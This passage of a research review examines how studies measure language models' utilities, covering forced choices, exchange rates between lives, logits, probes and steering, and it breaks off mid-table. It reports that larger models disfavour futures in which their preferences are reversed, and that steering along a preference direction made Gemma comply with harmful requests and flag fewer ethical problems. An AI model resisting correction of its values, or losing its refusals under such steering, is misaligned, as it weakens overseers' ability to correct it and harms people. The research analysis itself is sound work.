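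Noise lowers held-out accuracy as well. If a model's true probability of choosing the horse over the kayak is 0.6, then out of twenty answers the kayak will win a majority about 13 per cent of the time, and the two will tie about 12 per cent of the time. Even correct utilities would fail on some of these pairs, so the highest expected score is lower for a noisy model than for a decisive one. The film study *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* corrects for this by comparing each model's held-out accuracy with the best that its consistency on repeated questions would allow. The fitted utilities reached 82 to 90 per cent of that maximum.

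When Mazeika and colleagues changed the sampling temperature for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the fitted mean utilities hardly moved, with correlations above 0.99. This suggests that the noise in a model's choices can change without changing how it ranks the options. To find out how much of the trend with scale is due to noise, a researcher could adjust each model's temperature until all of them were equally decisive, then compare their cycles and held-out accuracy.

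### What the MMLU score stands for

The horizontal axis in these comparisons is the model's MMLU score, not its number of parameters or amount of training. MMLU questions have four lettered options, and the model must give the letter of the correct one. A model that sometimes confuses which letter belongs to which option will do badly on MMLU and will also give erratic answers to forced choices, whatever its values. Some of the correlation may therefore reflect skill with lettered options. Mazeika and colleagues observe that small models more often pick the same letter in both orders, which fits this explanation, although they interpret the habit as a way of expressing indifference.

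The evidence is also weaker than the number of models suggests. A correlation of 0.756 means that MMLU scores account for about 57 per cent of the variation in accuracy, and a correlation that strong would be very unlikely to arise by chance among 23 independent models. But nearly all the open models come from a few families, such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, and members of a family share much of their training data and methods, so there are effectively fewer than 23 independent cases.

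A deeper difficulty with the scale result is that almost any judgement should become more orderly as a model learns more. A model that barely understands what a carbon tax is can't rank it consistently against anything, on any criterion. If researchers asked the same 23 models which of two outcomes costs more, or which is more likely to appear in a newspaper, the fits would probably improve with MMLU score too. The scale result would support a claim about values in particular if preferences became coherent faster than these other judgements, or in a different way. Without that comparison, the result shows only that larger models answer comparative questions more consistently.

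### Judging which outcome people think better

A language model's choices could fit a utility function very well even if the model had no preferences and simply estimated which outcome people would generally consider better. Thurstone's judges of handwriting produced orderly scales in the same way. In the conference version, Mazeika and colleagues contrast their finding with the view that models are just parroting biases from their training data. Their evidence counts against haphazard parroting, in which each answer copies a separate scrap of text. But an accurate estimate of human opinion would be just as coherent as a value system, and would also become more coherent as models learned more.

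They compared the utilities of every pair of models and found that the utilities grew more similar as MMLU scores rose, even between models from different developers. They suggest that the cause is pre-training on overlapping data. We should expect this convergence if models are estimating what the writers of those texts tend to favour, because better models' estimates would be closer to the truth and so to each other. But separate value systems could also converge through shared data, so convergence does not show which reading is right.

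The film study examines more directly what the utilities track, by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to choices among 200 films by eight models from four developers. The models chose films that critics acclaimed but few people watched over commercial hits without critical recognition in 66 to 88 per cent of direct comparisons, and in each family the larger model favoured the acclaimed films more. A film's average user rating on IMDb was the strongest single predictor of its score. Together with the film's era, its number of IMDb votes and its category (acclaimed, commercial or both), the rating accounted for 54 per cent of the variation. The models had watched none of these films, and their scores follow opinions that they could have read about.

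The models do not simply follow the taste of the general public. When the prompt asked for a recommendation to a general audience, the ranking correlated at only about 0.3 with the rankings from prompts about preferring, liking or taste, which correlated at about 0.85 with one another. If the models are estimating opinion when asked what they prefer, they are estimating the opinion of critics and enthusiasts more than that of cinema audiences. The result is also compatible with the models having acquired their own taste from critics, as people often do.

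The method also finds utilities that fit well when the model is describing someone else. Mazeika and colleagues told Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 that it was a particular politician and asked it the same kind of forced choices. The fitted utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.13 for Sanders and Donald Trump. This doesn't show that Llama holds all these politicians' values. Because the same model can produce different sets of utilities when prompted to, a good fit when it is given no persona does not establish that those utilities are any more the model's own than the others.

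Fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) can also change the utilities. The researchers had a language model play American citizens with profiles drawn from census data, and collected six citizens' votes on each of 12,746 questions. An eight-billion-parameter Llama agreed with the majority of these simulated citizens on 73.2 per cent of the test questions before fine-tuning, and on 90.6 per cent after fine-tuning on about 10,000 of the other questions. The test questions were new, but they combined outcomes from the same set of 373, most of which must have appeared in training. The model may therefore have learned how the citizens rank these outcomes without acquiring values that would apply to unfamiliar ones.

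The strongest evidence against the estimation reading comes from results few people would endorse, the best known of which concern the value of human lives.

### Ten American lives for one Japanese life

Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. It also ranked American lives below Chinese ones and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones. In a similar comparison of religions, one atheist counted as much as about ten Christians. The researchers calculated these ratios from GPT-4o's choices between outcomes, such as different numbers of people from different countries being saved from terminal illness, and did not ask the model for the ratios themselves.

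They first fitted a utility to every combination of a group and a number, as they had for the 500 outcomes. Then they drew a curve through the utilities for each group $X$:

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

Here $N$ is the number of people, the slope $a_X$ measures how much the number matters, and $b_X$ is the utility of saving one person from the group. With a logarithmic curve, going from 10 people to 100 adds as much utility as going from 100 to 1,000. Where the curve fitted badly, they left the group out. The exchange rate is the ratio of the two numbers at which the two curves have equal utility. If both countries have the same slope $a$, it is

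$$\frac{N_{\text{US}}}{N_{\text{Japan}}} = e^{(b_{\text{Japan}} - b_{\text{US}})/a}$$

The arbitrary zero point and unit of the utilities cancel out of this formula, which is an advantage over comparing the utilities themselves. But because the formula divides by the slope, the same exchange rate of ten can come from a strong preference in a model whose choices depend heavily on numbers, or from a slight preference in a model whose choices barely depend on them. The table shows three such cases, assuming a standard deviation of 1 for every outcome.

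| Slope $a$ | Utility gap at equal numbers | Choices for Japan at equal numbers | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.30 | 95% | 10 |
| 0.25 | 0.58 | 66% | 10 |
| 0.05 | 0.12 | 53% | 10 |

In the last row, the model chooses the Japanese group 53 times out of 100, barely distinguishable from a coin flip. Its choices depend so little on the number of people that it would take ten times as many Americans to offset this slight lean. A newspaper reader seeing "ten to one" would imagine something like the first row. To learn which row GPT-4o resembles, we need its choice shares or slopes as well as the exchange rates.

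If the slopes differ between countries, there is no single exchange rate either, because the ratio depends on how many lives are at stake. The fitting procedure also treats "100 people" and "1,000 people" from the same country as unrelated options, so it may not give the larger group the higher utility. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure and checked for this by computing the rank correlation between the number saved and the fitted utility for each religion, species and country.

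When the paper appeared, some readers objected that "willing to trade off" describes much more than the experiment measured. The phrase suggests that GPT-4o would give wartime advice that sacrificed nearly ten Americans to save one Japanese person. It might also suggest that GPT-4o would count one Japanese life as ten American lives when comparing charities, or accept ten times the risk of fatal accidents at a factory in Ohio as at one in Osaka. A researcher could test each prediction by simulating the situation and changing only the nationalities. The forced choices provide very little evidence about any of these predictions, because the model only answers with a letter, and its answer affects no one.

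The prompt is also ambiguous, because it presents the options as "observations about the state of the world" without specifying that the group not chosen dies. A model could take the question to be which news it would rather hear, and patients recovering is less remarkable news in a country with advanced hospitals than elsewhere. That might explain a gap between the United States and Pakistan, but it would hardly explain one between the United States and Japan.

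A defender of the result can answer that stated values matter even if nobody acts on them. If a hospital administrator said in a survey that one Japanese patient was worth ten American patients, her employer would be right to worry before she had made any decisions. This is a fair reply and gives developers a reason to investigate. But the administrator presumably understands the question and means what she says, and both are in doubt for GPT-4o. According to Mazeika and colleagues, the model may deny preferring one country's people to another's when asked outright. They take its choices to reveal preferences that the denial hides. The disagreement between the two kinds of stated answer could equally be a reason to trust neither until the model has to act.

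The exchange rates count against the simplest version of the estimation reading. Much of the text that language models learn from is in English, and a model that estimated the average opinion of its writers would have no obvious reason to value American lives so little. Most people also would not value GPT-4o's wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, as the fitted utilities do when the options are quality-adjusted life years (each equal to one year in full health). It is unclear what a year in full health would be for a language model, so GPT-4o had to interpret those options too. The national ranking could still reflect some other judgement, such as which group gets less attention or which answer a rater would have praised during training.

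Mazeika and colleagues used the same utilities to examine other values. GPT-4o's choices between \$1,000 now and a larger sum up to five years later followed a hyperbolic curve, as human choices tend to. Larger models were more opposed to outcomes that would give an AI coercive power and to futures in which their own preferences, particularly the stronger ones, had been reversed. The researchers note that the result on reversed preferences does not show that present models actively resist such changes. Like the exchange rates, that result depends on distances between utilities, which the accuracy figures do not test.

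### Later fits with the same method

Newer models have replaced all those in the 2025 study, both the five proprietary models and the open ones. The exchange rates therefore describe GPT-4o and may not hold for current OpenAI models. Researchers still use the method on newer models, with some changes.

Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, fitted a utility model to forced choices by GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from November 2025. A panel of up to 23 experts settled on 48 principles for using AI in teaching. Autenrieth turned each principle into three scenarios, one that follows it, one that is neutral and one that contradicts it. He then asked the model, in German, to choose between the two scenarios in each of the 10,296 possible pairs, ten times per pair. Only 22 of 10,000 sampled triples formed a cycle, and the fitted utilities matched the majority choice in 92.79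 per cent of pairs.

These figures are as high as those for the best models in 2025, but they come from an easier test. Autenrieth measured accuracy on the pairs used for fitting, not on held-out pairs, although 288 parameters could not overfit 10,296 pairs much. More importantly, about two thirds of the pairs compared different kinds of scenario, such as one that follows a principle and one that violates another. A model that could recognise what educators approve of would get most of these right. The scenario with the lowest utility portrayed Western culture as superior, and the one with the highest had an AI adapt automatically to a visual impairment. GPT-5.1's choices were also consistent on matters where the experts disagreed, such as emotional support from an AI, so they did not only reproduce an agreed view.

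Choices are less consistent and harder to predict when the options are more alike. In the film study, which tested models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, held-out accuracy was between 69 and 83 per cent, and 3.8 to 12.7 per cent of triples formed cycles. The study used Bradley–Terry scores and, like Mazeika and colleagues, concentrated on close pairs. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are almost certainly more capable than GPT-4o, yet their accuracy was lower. Comparing percentages between studies can therefore mislead, because accuracy depends on how much the options differ as well as on the model choosing.

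The film study also simulated choices from its fitted Bradley–Terry scores, and 16 to 20 per cent of triples formed cycles, more than in the language models' real answers. It ran the language models at temperature 0, where repeated answers to one question almost always agreed. The randomness in the fitted model therefore mostly accounts for stable choices that do not fit the best single ranking, rather than for variation between repeated answers. Distances between such scores measure how well the rest of the choices support an ordering of two films, not how strongly the language model prefers one to the other.

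*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* sets aside 5 per cent of all pairs before fitting, so its held-out pairs are typical of the whole set. With 136 to 168 outcomes per topic, that gives 459 to 701 pairs for testing. If a model refuses to choose or gives an unusable answer, the study counts half a vote for each option, so a refusal to compare two groups of people looks the same as indifference between them.

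Cycles are also easier to avoid among randomly selected options than among close ones. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) therefore draws its triples from adjacent options in the fitted ranking, where a noisy chooser is most likely to be inconsistent. It collects 12,500 comparisons among 500 concepts and fits a Thurstone model that gives every option the same variance, as in Case V. The test is stricter because of these triples and because the fit has about half as many parameters.

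*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) extends the observation about simulated politicians. It gave a model six personas, including a slacker, a contrarian and a mathematician, and fitted separate Thurstone utilities over 6,000 tasks for each persona and for the ordinary assistant. The correlations between these seven sets of utilities were mostly weak and positive, and none exceeded 0.51. Since the same weights produced all seven sets, studies that use no persona measure the utilities of the assistant character that developers train the model to play, as it answers a short question in an otherwise empty conversation.

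## Reading utilities from a model's internal scores

Thurstone and Bradley–Terry fits infer a model's utilities from its answers. When the model's weights are public, a researcher can also examine the numbers that produced those answers. These include the hidden states, which are long lists of numbers the model computes at each layer, and the logits it computes at the end.

### Softmax as a random utility model

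Buchanan and Foster start from the logits. They prove that sampling from a softmax is exactly a random utility model, in which token $i$ has the following utility on each draw:

$$U_i = u_i + \tau\,\varepsilon_i$$

Here $\varepsilon_i$ is Gumbel noise, drawn independently for each token, and $u_i$ and $\tau$ are the logit and the temperature from the softmax formula. The proof is the one that derives Luce's formula from Gumbel noise, with the logit in place of the log score and the temperature scaling the noise.

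An economist who studies travellers sees only their choices, and has to assume something about the noise before she can estimate their utilities. For a language model, one pass over the prompt gives the utilities as logits, and whoever runs the model sets the noise. This removes two of the usual difficulties. The noise has the same shape for every token, so the more frequent token always has the higher logit. Near-certain choices, which can leave a Bradley–Terry fit without a finite estimate, also become measurable. If a model picks a letter 999,999 times in a million, the researcher can read off a logit gap of 13.8.

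The identity establishes much less about preference, because any set of positive probabilities over a single list of options can be written as a softmax by taking the logarithm of each probability as its utility. A weather forecaster who gives sun 60 per cent, cloud 30 and rain 10 has "utilities" of 1.79, 1.10 and 0, with rain set to zero, even if she would prefer rain. The noise is also only a way of describing the draw, since a program can pick a token with one random number without adding noise to any logit.

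The same formula applies to every token a model writes, including answers to factual questions. If a prompt asks whether the capital of Australia is (A) Sydney or (B) Canberra, the gap between the two letters' logits is a utility gap in the same sense as the gap between horse and kayak, although most people would call the gap between the letters confidence.

Finally, these utilities belong to tokens within one prompt. The logits put all the tokens in a single order, so they can't form a cycle, and striking out one token leaves the odds among the others unchanged, as Luce's axiom requires. But if the next prompt offers a kayak and ten dollars, the model computes new logits from new text, and nothing in the softmax makes them agree with the old ones. Buchanan and Foster are clear about this. To get from letters to options they assume that

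$$u_i = \kappa V_i + \zeta$$

where $V_i$ is the utility of the option that letter $i$ stands for, $\zeta$ is an amount common to all tokens in the prompt, and $\kappa$ is a conversion rate that stays the same from prompt to prompt. This assumption carries the claim about preferences, and unlike the identity it could turn out to be false.

### Temperature and the apparent strength of a preference

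Dividing the logits by the temperature $\tau$ raises the odds between any two options to the power $1/\tau$. If a model picks the horse over the kayak with odds of 2 to 1 at temperature 1, it does so with odds of 2², or 4 to 1, at temperature 0.5. The table also includes the ten dollars, against which the horse has odds of 6 to 1 at temperature 1.

| Temperature | Horse over kayak | Horse over ten dollars |
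|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 to 1 (59%) | 2.4 to 1 (71%) |
| 1 | 2 to 1 (67%) | 6 to 1 (86%) |
| 0.5 | 4 to 1 (80%) | 36 to 1 (97%) |
| 0.1 | 1,024 to 1 (99.9%) | 60 million to 1 |

The logits are the same in every row. Changing the temperature preserves the order of the options and the ratio between utility gaps. The gap between horse and money is about 2.6 times the gap between horse and kayak at every temperature.

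This kind of uniform stretching does not change the correlation between two sets of utilities. For one-letter answers, the formula therefore predicts roughly the near-perfect correlations that Mazeika and colleagues found between utilities fitted at different temperatures.

### Twelve models choosing portfolios

To test whether logits behave like utilities across prompts, Buchanan and Foster gave investment choices to twelve models that answer without reasoning first. Seven were open models from Google, Meta, Mistral AI and Alibaba, and five were proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each prompt offered a menu of two portfolios, A and B, and gave each portfolio's expected return and its standard deviation, the measure of risk. Returns ran from 2 to 18 per cent and standard deviations from 10 to 55. Buchanan and Foster read the open models' logits directly and, for the proprietary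 models, mostly sampled 20 to 50 answers per menu.

They scored each model from 0 to 1 on six diagnostics.

| Diagnostic | What a perfect score requires | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | All probability falls on the letters offered | 0.758 (Llama 3.1 70B) | 1.000 |
| Monotonicity | The model favours a portfolio with higher return and lower risk | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Continuity | As one portfolio gradually improves, its odds against a fixed one pass through even | 1.000 | 1.000 |
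| Transitivity | If the first two pairs imply an order, the third pair follows it | 0.857 (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Two identical portfolios split the choices evenly | 0.000 (three models) | 0.836 (Llama 3.1 8B) |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Adding a clearly worse third portfolio leaves the odds between the first two unchanged | 0.122 (Gemma 4 31B) | 0.920 (Llama 3.1 8B) |

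The top scores are good evidence that the models read the numbers and use them in a regular way. However, some of these tests are easy to pass. Monotonicity requires only that the better portfolio have the higher probability, by any margin. The researchers test continuity only where the model already ranks one end of the path above the fixed portfolio and the other end below it, so its odds must be even somewhere along the path. The completeness test measures whether the model keeps to the reply format, whereas philosophers use the term for whether it ranks the options at all. A simple formula applied to two numbers would also never produce a cycle, so transitivity is less impressive here than in choices between things like kayaks and carbon taxes.

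The scores for monotonicity, continuity, transitivity and irrelevant alternatives also describe the models only after a correction for position. Suppose the logit gap in favour of letter A is 3 when the horse is option A and 1 when the kayak is option A. Half the difference, (3 − 1)/2 = 1, is the horse's advantage, and the remaining 2 is a bonus for being listed first. The identity counts that bonus as part of the letter's utility, but it can't be part of the horse's.

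The measured strength of the preference depends on how one removes the bonus for coming first. In this example the model picks the horse 95 per cent of the time when it comes first and 27 per cent when it comes second. Pooling the answers, as most studies do, gives 61 per cent, which a Bradley–Terry fit would convert to a utility gap of 0.45. Averaging the logits gives a gap of 1, more than twice as large.

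### Position, added options and near-indifference

Reflexivity isolates the position bonus because the two portfolios are identical except for their position. A score of 0.5 means a 75 to 25 split between the two letters, and a score near 0 means one letter gets almost the entire share. GPT-4o scored 0.009 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.000.

A bonus for the option listed first hardly matters when one option is far better. With a bonus of 2 and an advantage of 6, the model picks the better option 99.97 per cent of the time when that option comes first and 98 per cent when it comes second. With an advantage of 0.5, the figures are 92 and 18 per cent, so the model usually picks whichever option comes first.

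Buchanan and Foster's appendix gives evidence that position bias affects choices between different portfolios, although their main text says that it appears only when the portfolios are exactly the same and so has no economic consequence. For the seven open models, they counted how often a model picked the same slot in both orders. This never happened in the 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was better on both measures. Position decided 14 per cent of the comparisons where a higher return came with higher risk, and 42 per cent of those where the researchers had matched the two portfolios in estimated utility. The 14 per cent figure is the important one, because trade-offs between return and risk are where an investor's preferences should matter. Studies that fit utilities to forced choices also tend to concentrate their questions on close pairs.

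The failures on irrelevant alternatives show most directly that the identity does not carry over from tokens to options. Luce's axiom holds for the letters in any one prompt, but adding a third portfolio changes the prompt, which changes the gap between the first two portfolios' scores. A value of 0.5 on this diagnostic means that the odds between those two tripled or fell to a third. Debreu's bus example doesn't explain the result, because the third portfolio isn't a near-duplicate that could split another option's share. The population reading doesn't easily explain it either, because if each person has a fixed ranking, adding an option that nobody picks leaves the other options' shares unchanged.

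The scores do exaggerate some of these failures. The measure uses odds, so a move from 99 to 99.9 per cent counts as much as one from 50 to 91. It also depends on temperature, since odds that triple at temperature 1 grow ninefold at 0.5, which lowers the score from 0.5 to 0.2. Gemma 4, with the worst score, has by far the largest logit gaps of the open models. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the models' rankings are fairly stable but the intensity of their preferences is not, and that this instability affects choices visibly only when a model is nearly indifferent. This seems right, although it leaves little support for measuring how much a model prefers one option to another.

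### How far the estimated risk preferences hold

The second half of the experiment fits a formula to the logit gaps. Each portfolio has the utility

$$V = \mu - \beta(\mu^2 + \sigma^2)$$

where $\mu$ is the expected return, $\sigma$ the standard deviation, and $\beta$ the aversion to risk. All twelve models had a positive $\beta$, ranging from about 0.003 to 0.011. Take a safe portfolio with a return of 5 per cent and a standard deviation of 10, and a risky one with 8 and 25. By the fitted formula, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3 prefers the risky portfolio (5.7 against 4.6) and Ministral 3 prefers the safe one (3.6 against 0.2).

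The conversion rate $\kappa$ varied much more, from 0.039 for the smallest Llama to 1.48 for Gemma 4. One extra unit of utility multiplies the odds by 1.04 in the Llama model and by 4.4 in Gemma 4. This 38-fold difference in $\kappa$ does not necessarily mean that Gemma 4 has a stronger preference for money, since running the Llama model at a temperature of about 0.026 would give it the same odds as Gemma 4.

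$\kappa$ also isn't quite the constant that the assumption requires. The researchers had selected menus with large and varied differences between the portfolios. When they drew menus at random instead, $\kappa$ rose by almost 40 per cent for Gemma 4 and the larger Qwen, while $\beta$ moved by about a tenth or less. The formula accounted for 89 to 98 per cent of the variation in the open models' logit gaps on the selected menus, but only 48 to 71 per cent on the random ones. As with temperature, ratios are more stable than absolute sizes.

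Buchanan and Foster then checked the method against a known answer by fine-tuning the eight-billion-parameter Llama to have a chosen risk aversion. With a target of 0.0045, they recovered 0.00456 on menus the model had not seen in training. In an earlier version of the training, with a target of 0.0001, the formula accounted for 99.97 per cent of the variation in the logit gaps, yet the model scored only 0.36 on irrelevant alternatives. The formula can therefore fit pairs closely even when longer menus cause large shifts. The score rose to 0.95 after the researchers added training terms that penalised effects of position and of extra options.

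These results are for answers given in one token. The position effect grew in four models that wrote out their reasoning first, from 0.17 to 2.6 logits in the small Llama. Letting a model reason before it answers therefore does not reliably reveal a preference less affected by position.

### Probes on hidden states

Logits exist only for the reply that the prompt asks for. To find out whether a model computes something like a utility before anyone asks it to choose, researchers train linear probes on its hidden states. A probe multiplies each of the thousands of numbers in a hidden state by a weight and adds up the results to predict some quantity. Training finds the weights that predict best.

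Mazeika and colleagues showed language models each outcome on its own and trained probes to predict its mean and variance in a Thurstone model of the language model's choices. The probes predicted choices more accurately in larger models and from later layers. In the largest models, they were nearly as accurate as utilities fitted separately for each outcome. The researchers conclude that the utilities exist inside the models as well as in their behaviour.

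The result shows that a simple sum over the hidden state can predict the choices. A capable model's hidden states also contain information about an outcome's price, its likelihood and how pleasant people would find it. If the choices follow any of these, a probe trained on the choices will find it. A probe therefore adds evidence only when it passes a test whose result the choices did not already determine. For example, it might predict the model's choices on topics outside the probe's training data, or the probe's output might change when the model's preferences change.

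*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* runs several such tests on probes of two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. The researchers trained the probes on 4,000 tasks and tested them on 1,000 others. The probes' predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. The correlations were 0.83 and 0.87 when the researchers left a whole topic, such as mathematics, out of the training. Probes on a separate model that encodes only a text's content did worse, so the hidden states contain information about the model's choices that this encoding of the task lacks.

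The researchers also changed the model's preferences while keeping the tasks the same. When a prompt told the model that it adored cheese, the probe's scores for tasks about cheese rose with the model's choices (a correlation of about 0.95). They then paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics and used the probe to score replies that fulfilled them. For Gemma's ordinary assistant character, the harmless replies scored 4.5 points higher. Under a prompt that gave Gemma an evil persona, the harmful ones scored 1.2 points higher. The text-only probe favoured the harmless replies in both conditions. If the main probe had tracked only a fixed property of the task, such as whether it was dangerous, its scores could not have reversed in this way.

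The probe also scored true statements higher than false ones, although it was trained on choices between tasks. The researchers take this as a sign that the probe measures something general about what the model evaluates as good. It could equally be measuring what the current character ought to write, such as true statements for a helpful assistant or harmful replies for an evil one.

### Changing the direction and watching the choice

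The weights of a probe define a direction in the space of hidden states. In steering, a researcher shifts the hidden states along this direction while the model computes an answer. If the model's choices change, the direction influences them, which successful prediction alone cannot show.

In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) looked for utilities over risky gambles in the hidden states of Gemma-2-9B. They had the model choose between two random gambles, kept the winner, paired it with a new gamble, and repeated this 3,000 times. If the choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, a gamble is the current winner in proportion to its score, so the utilities can be estimated from the run. They then found the direction in the hidden states that best predicted these utilities. Adding it moved the model towards the risky option in four standard gambles,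 and subtracting it moved the model towards the safe one. A direction computed by contrasting words about risk with words about safety had little effect, so the model seems to represent the subject of risk and the inclination to take risks at least partly separately.

They chose the layer that gave the largest effect on those same four gambles, which biases the reported effect upward. Directions from the same procedure also changed how risky the model rated events such as cheating in an exam. Part of the change in its choices may therefore come from a change in how it estimates risks, which in a person we would call a change of belief.

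*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* reports the strongest steering result. While Gemma read two tasks and chose which to carry out, the researchers added the probe's direction to its activations on the words of one task and subtracted it on the words of the other. Gemma chose the first task about 1 per cent of the time under the strongest steering against it and about 99 per cent under the strongest steering towards it. A random direction of the same size had no effect. The probe was trained only on the assistant's choices, but steering with its direction also changed how often every other persona the researchers tested chose the first task, from about 5 to 95 per cent on average.

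They report this for Gemma only. An earlier write-up of the project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, described the effect of steering as weak but statistically significant, so the size of the effect evidently depends on how the intervention is done. In the later experiments, the effect was concentrated in layers 17 to 26 and peaked at layer 23, while the probe generalised best at layer 32.

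Successfully steering a model along one direction also doesn't show that this direction, rather than another, is the model's utility. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), which studies concepts such as truthfulness, uses the difference between a model's average hidden states for two classes of text. To a first approximation, the effect of steering along another direction depends on how much that direction overlaps with this difference. Effects predicted this way matched the shape of the measured effects, with correlations of 0.91 to 1.00, so many overlapping directions will steer a model to some degree. In Gemma, the difference also had a large component that neither separated the classes nor changed behaviour.

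The experiments on task choices in Gemma come closer to finding a preference in the mental-state sense than any fit to choices can, because the researchers changed an internal state and the model's choices changed as a result. It is less clear what that state represents. Steering along the same direction also made the model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse, and made it less likely to flag ethical problems in long documents. The direction might represent how good a task is, or it might be a more general signal to go ahead. Steering the model while it answers which of two tasks is longer, or which one most people would rather do, would help distinguish these possibilities. If steering changed those answers too, it would be affecting which option the model selects regardless of the question.

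## Tests of transitivity and monotonicity in language model choices

Held-out accuracy measures how much of a model's behaviour fits a single ranking. A researcher can also look directly for combinations of choices that no ranking allows, or that no set of utilities with ordinary noise could produce. Two teams did this in 2026, and both concluded that language models are less coherent than Mazeika and colleagues had reported.

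### Value ladders

Someone who prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B. In *Incoherent Values?*, Elena Ajayi, Angelica Chowdhury and Seth Lazar use this principle as a test. They took outcomes from the list that Mazeika and colleagues used and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three weaker and three stronger versions of each, making a seven-step ladder. One ladder in their slides starts with a human who feels "a faint flicker of contentment" for ten minutes. The fourth step is the original outcome, a human who is happy for ten minutes, and at the top step the person is happier than ever before.

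The researchers used another model, GPT-5.5, to audit the ladders. They kept a ladder only if GPT-5.5 chose the higher step in at least 95 per cent of comparisons and could put all seven shuffled steps back in order. GPT-5.5 also judged whether each step changed only the intended feature, but this check was lenient because the researchers kept ladders with inconclusive results. Of 146 ladders, nine passed it outright, 115 were inconclusive and 22 failed. A hundred ladders remained after all three checks.

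Each language model then chose between each step of a ladder and each of 30 fixed outcomes, such as saving one alligator from death. It answered each question 20 times at temperature 0, ten times with the options in each order. Each pairing of a ladder with a fixed outcome gives a curve of seven win rates, one for each step. The curve is strictly monotone if the win rate never falls from one step to the next. Each model has 3,000 such curves. The researchers tested 16 configurations, counting the same model with reasoning on and off as two.

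When the models compared two steps of the same ladder, they picked the higher one 97.3 per cent of the time on average. Only 59.5 per cent of their curves against the fixed outcomes were strictly monotone, and no configuration exceeded 80.1 per cent. The two averages are closer than they look, because a curve fails if it falls at any one of six steps. If falls were independent, a pass rate of 59.5 per cent would mean that about 8 per cent of steps went the wrong way.

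Some of these falls amount to cycles. Z.AI's GLM-4.5 chose the happy human over the alligator less often at step 4 than at step 3, and less often at step 7 than at step 6. If it picks the human at step 3 over the alligator, the alligator over the human at step 4, and the human at step 4 over the human at step 3, no ranking is consistent with all three choices.

If the win rate against the alligator falls from 90 per cent at one step to 70 per cent at a higher step, the choices form no cycle, but the fall is still a problem for the single-chooser reading. When a model nearly always picks the higher of the two steps over the lower, moderate stochastic transitivity requires it to pick the higher step over the alligator at least as often as it picks the lower one. Thurstone's model implies this condition even with unequal variances, so a real fall in the underlying win rate counts against the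 Thurstonian model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted.

### Sampling noise and temperature 0

Win rates based on 20 answers can fall from one step to the next by chance. If the true rates at two neighbouring steps are 0.50 and 0.55, the higher step will win fewer of its 20 trials than the lower one about a third of the time. Someone whose true rates rose evenly from 0.50 to 0.80 over the seven steps would produce a strictly monotone curve at most about one time in nine, even though her underlying preferences are monotone.

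This objection would be serious at temperature 1, but the models answered at temperature 0, where repeated answers barely vary, and the researchers report that win rates were mostly near 0 or 1. A fall in win rate therefore usually means that the model consistently changes its answer when a better outcome replaces a worse one. The researchers also define a resampling check for chance reversals but report no results from it.

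Temperature 0 has the drawback of magnifying small differences. Suppose the logit gap in favour of the happy human over the alligator is 0.1 at step 3 and −0.1 at step 4. At temperature 1 the win rate would fall from 52.5 to 47.5 per cent, but at temperature 0 it would fall from 100 to 0. Incidental differences in wording could easily cause a shift of that size in the logit gap. In the happiness ladder, the fourth step is a short sentence from the original list, while its neighbours are longer and more specific, and GLM-4.5's win rate first falls at that step. Reading the logit gaps, or testing several paraphrases of each step, would show whether a model is slightly unsteady near indifference or ranks much better outcomes below worse ones.

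Ajayi and colleagues argue that the falls are not just noise, because noise would spread evenly over topics. Among models with reasoning off, 68 per cent of curves about life and species were monotone, but only 38 per cent of those about personal freedom were. This argument is weak because in any random utility model noise reverses choices mainly where the options are close in utility, so it would be concentrated in topics with many close comparisons. The topics also have few ladders. Life and species has four, personal freedom has three, and religion, which also scored low, has one.

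### Trends, predictions and flat curves

A model could fail the strict test because the steps have no effect on its choices. To check for this, the researchers applied the Jonckheere–Terpstra test, which detects whether results tend to rise across ordered groups. They found a significant rising trend in 77.2 per cent of curves.

They also predicted choices on held-out pairs from the step number and the identity of the fixed outcome. They scored the predictions by the chance that a trial in which the model chose the ladder option received a higher predicted probability than one in which it did not, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The predictions scored 91.8 per cent on average, against 66.4 per cent when the researchers shuffled the step labels. The true labels did significantly better in 95.1 per cent of the combinations of model and ladder. The models therefore respond when an outcome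 improves but do not reliably order neighbouring steps. A coarse ranking would produce roughly this pattern, and could also produce GPT-4o's 92 per cent held-out accuracy.

The strict measure is also lenient in one respect, because it passes flat curves. If a model always saves the alligator, however happy the human would be, all seven win rates are zero and the curve never falls. Those preferences are defensible, but the curve doesn't show whether the model can extend its values to stronger and weaker cases. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest monotonicity score, 80.1 per cent, but the lowest share of rising trends, 58.0 per cent.

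The base version of GLM-4.5, which had no training after pre-training, has the lowest monotonicity score, 10.1 per cent. In the slides, the researchers take this as strong support for the view that a base model is a blend of many possible personas. However, they scored this model from its token probabilities, whereas the other models wrote out their answers. Exact probabilities almost never tie, so even a tiny dip counts as a failure, while a model with win rates of 0 and 1 can pass with many ties in a row.

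### Model size and reasoning

The results for GPT-5.4, which OpenAI offers in three sizes, bear most directly on the claim that coherence grows with scale.

| Model | Monotone, reasoning off | Monotone, reasoning on | Rising trend, reasoning off | Rising trend, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
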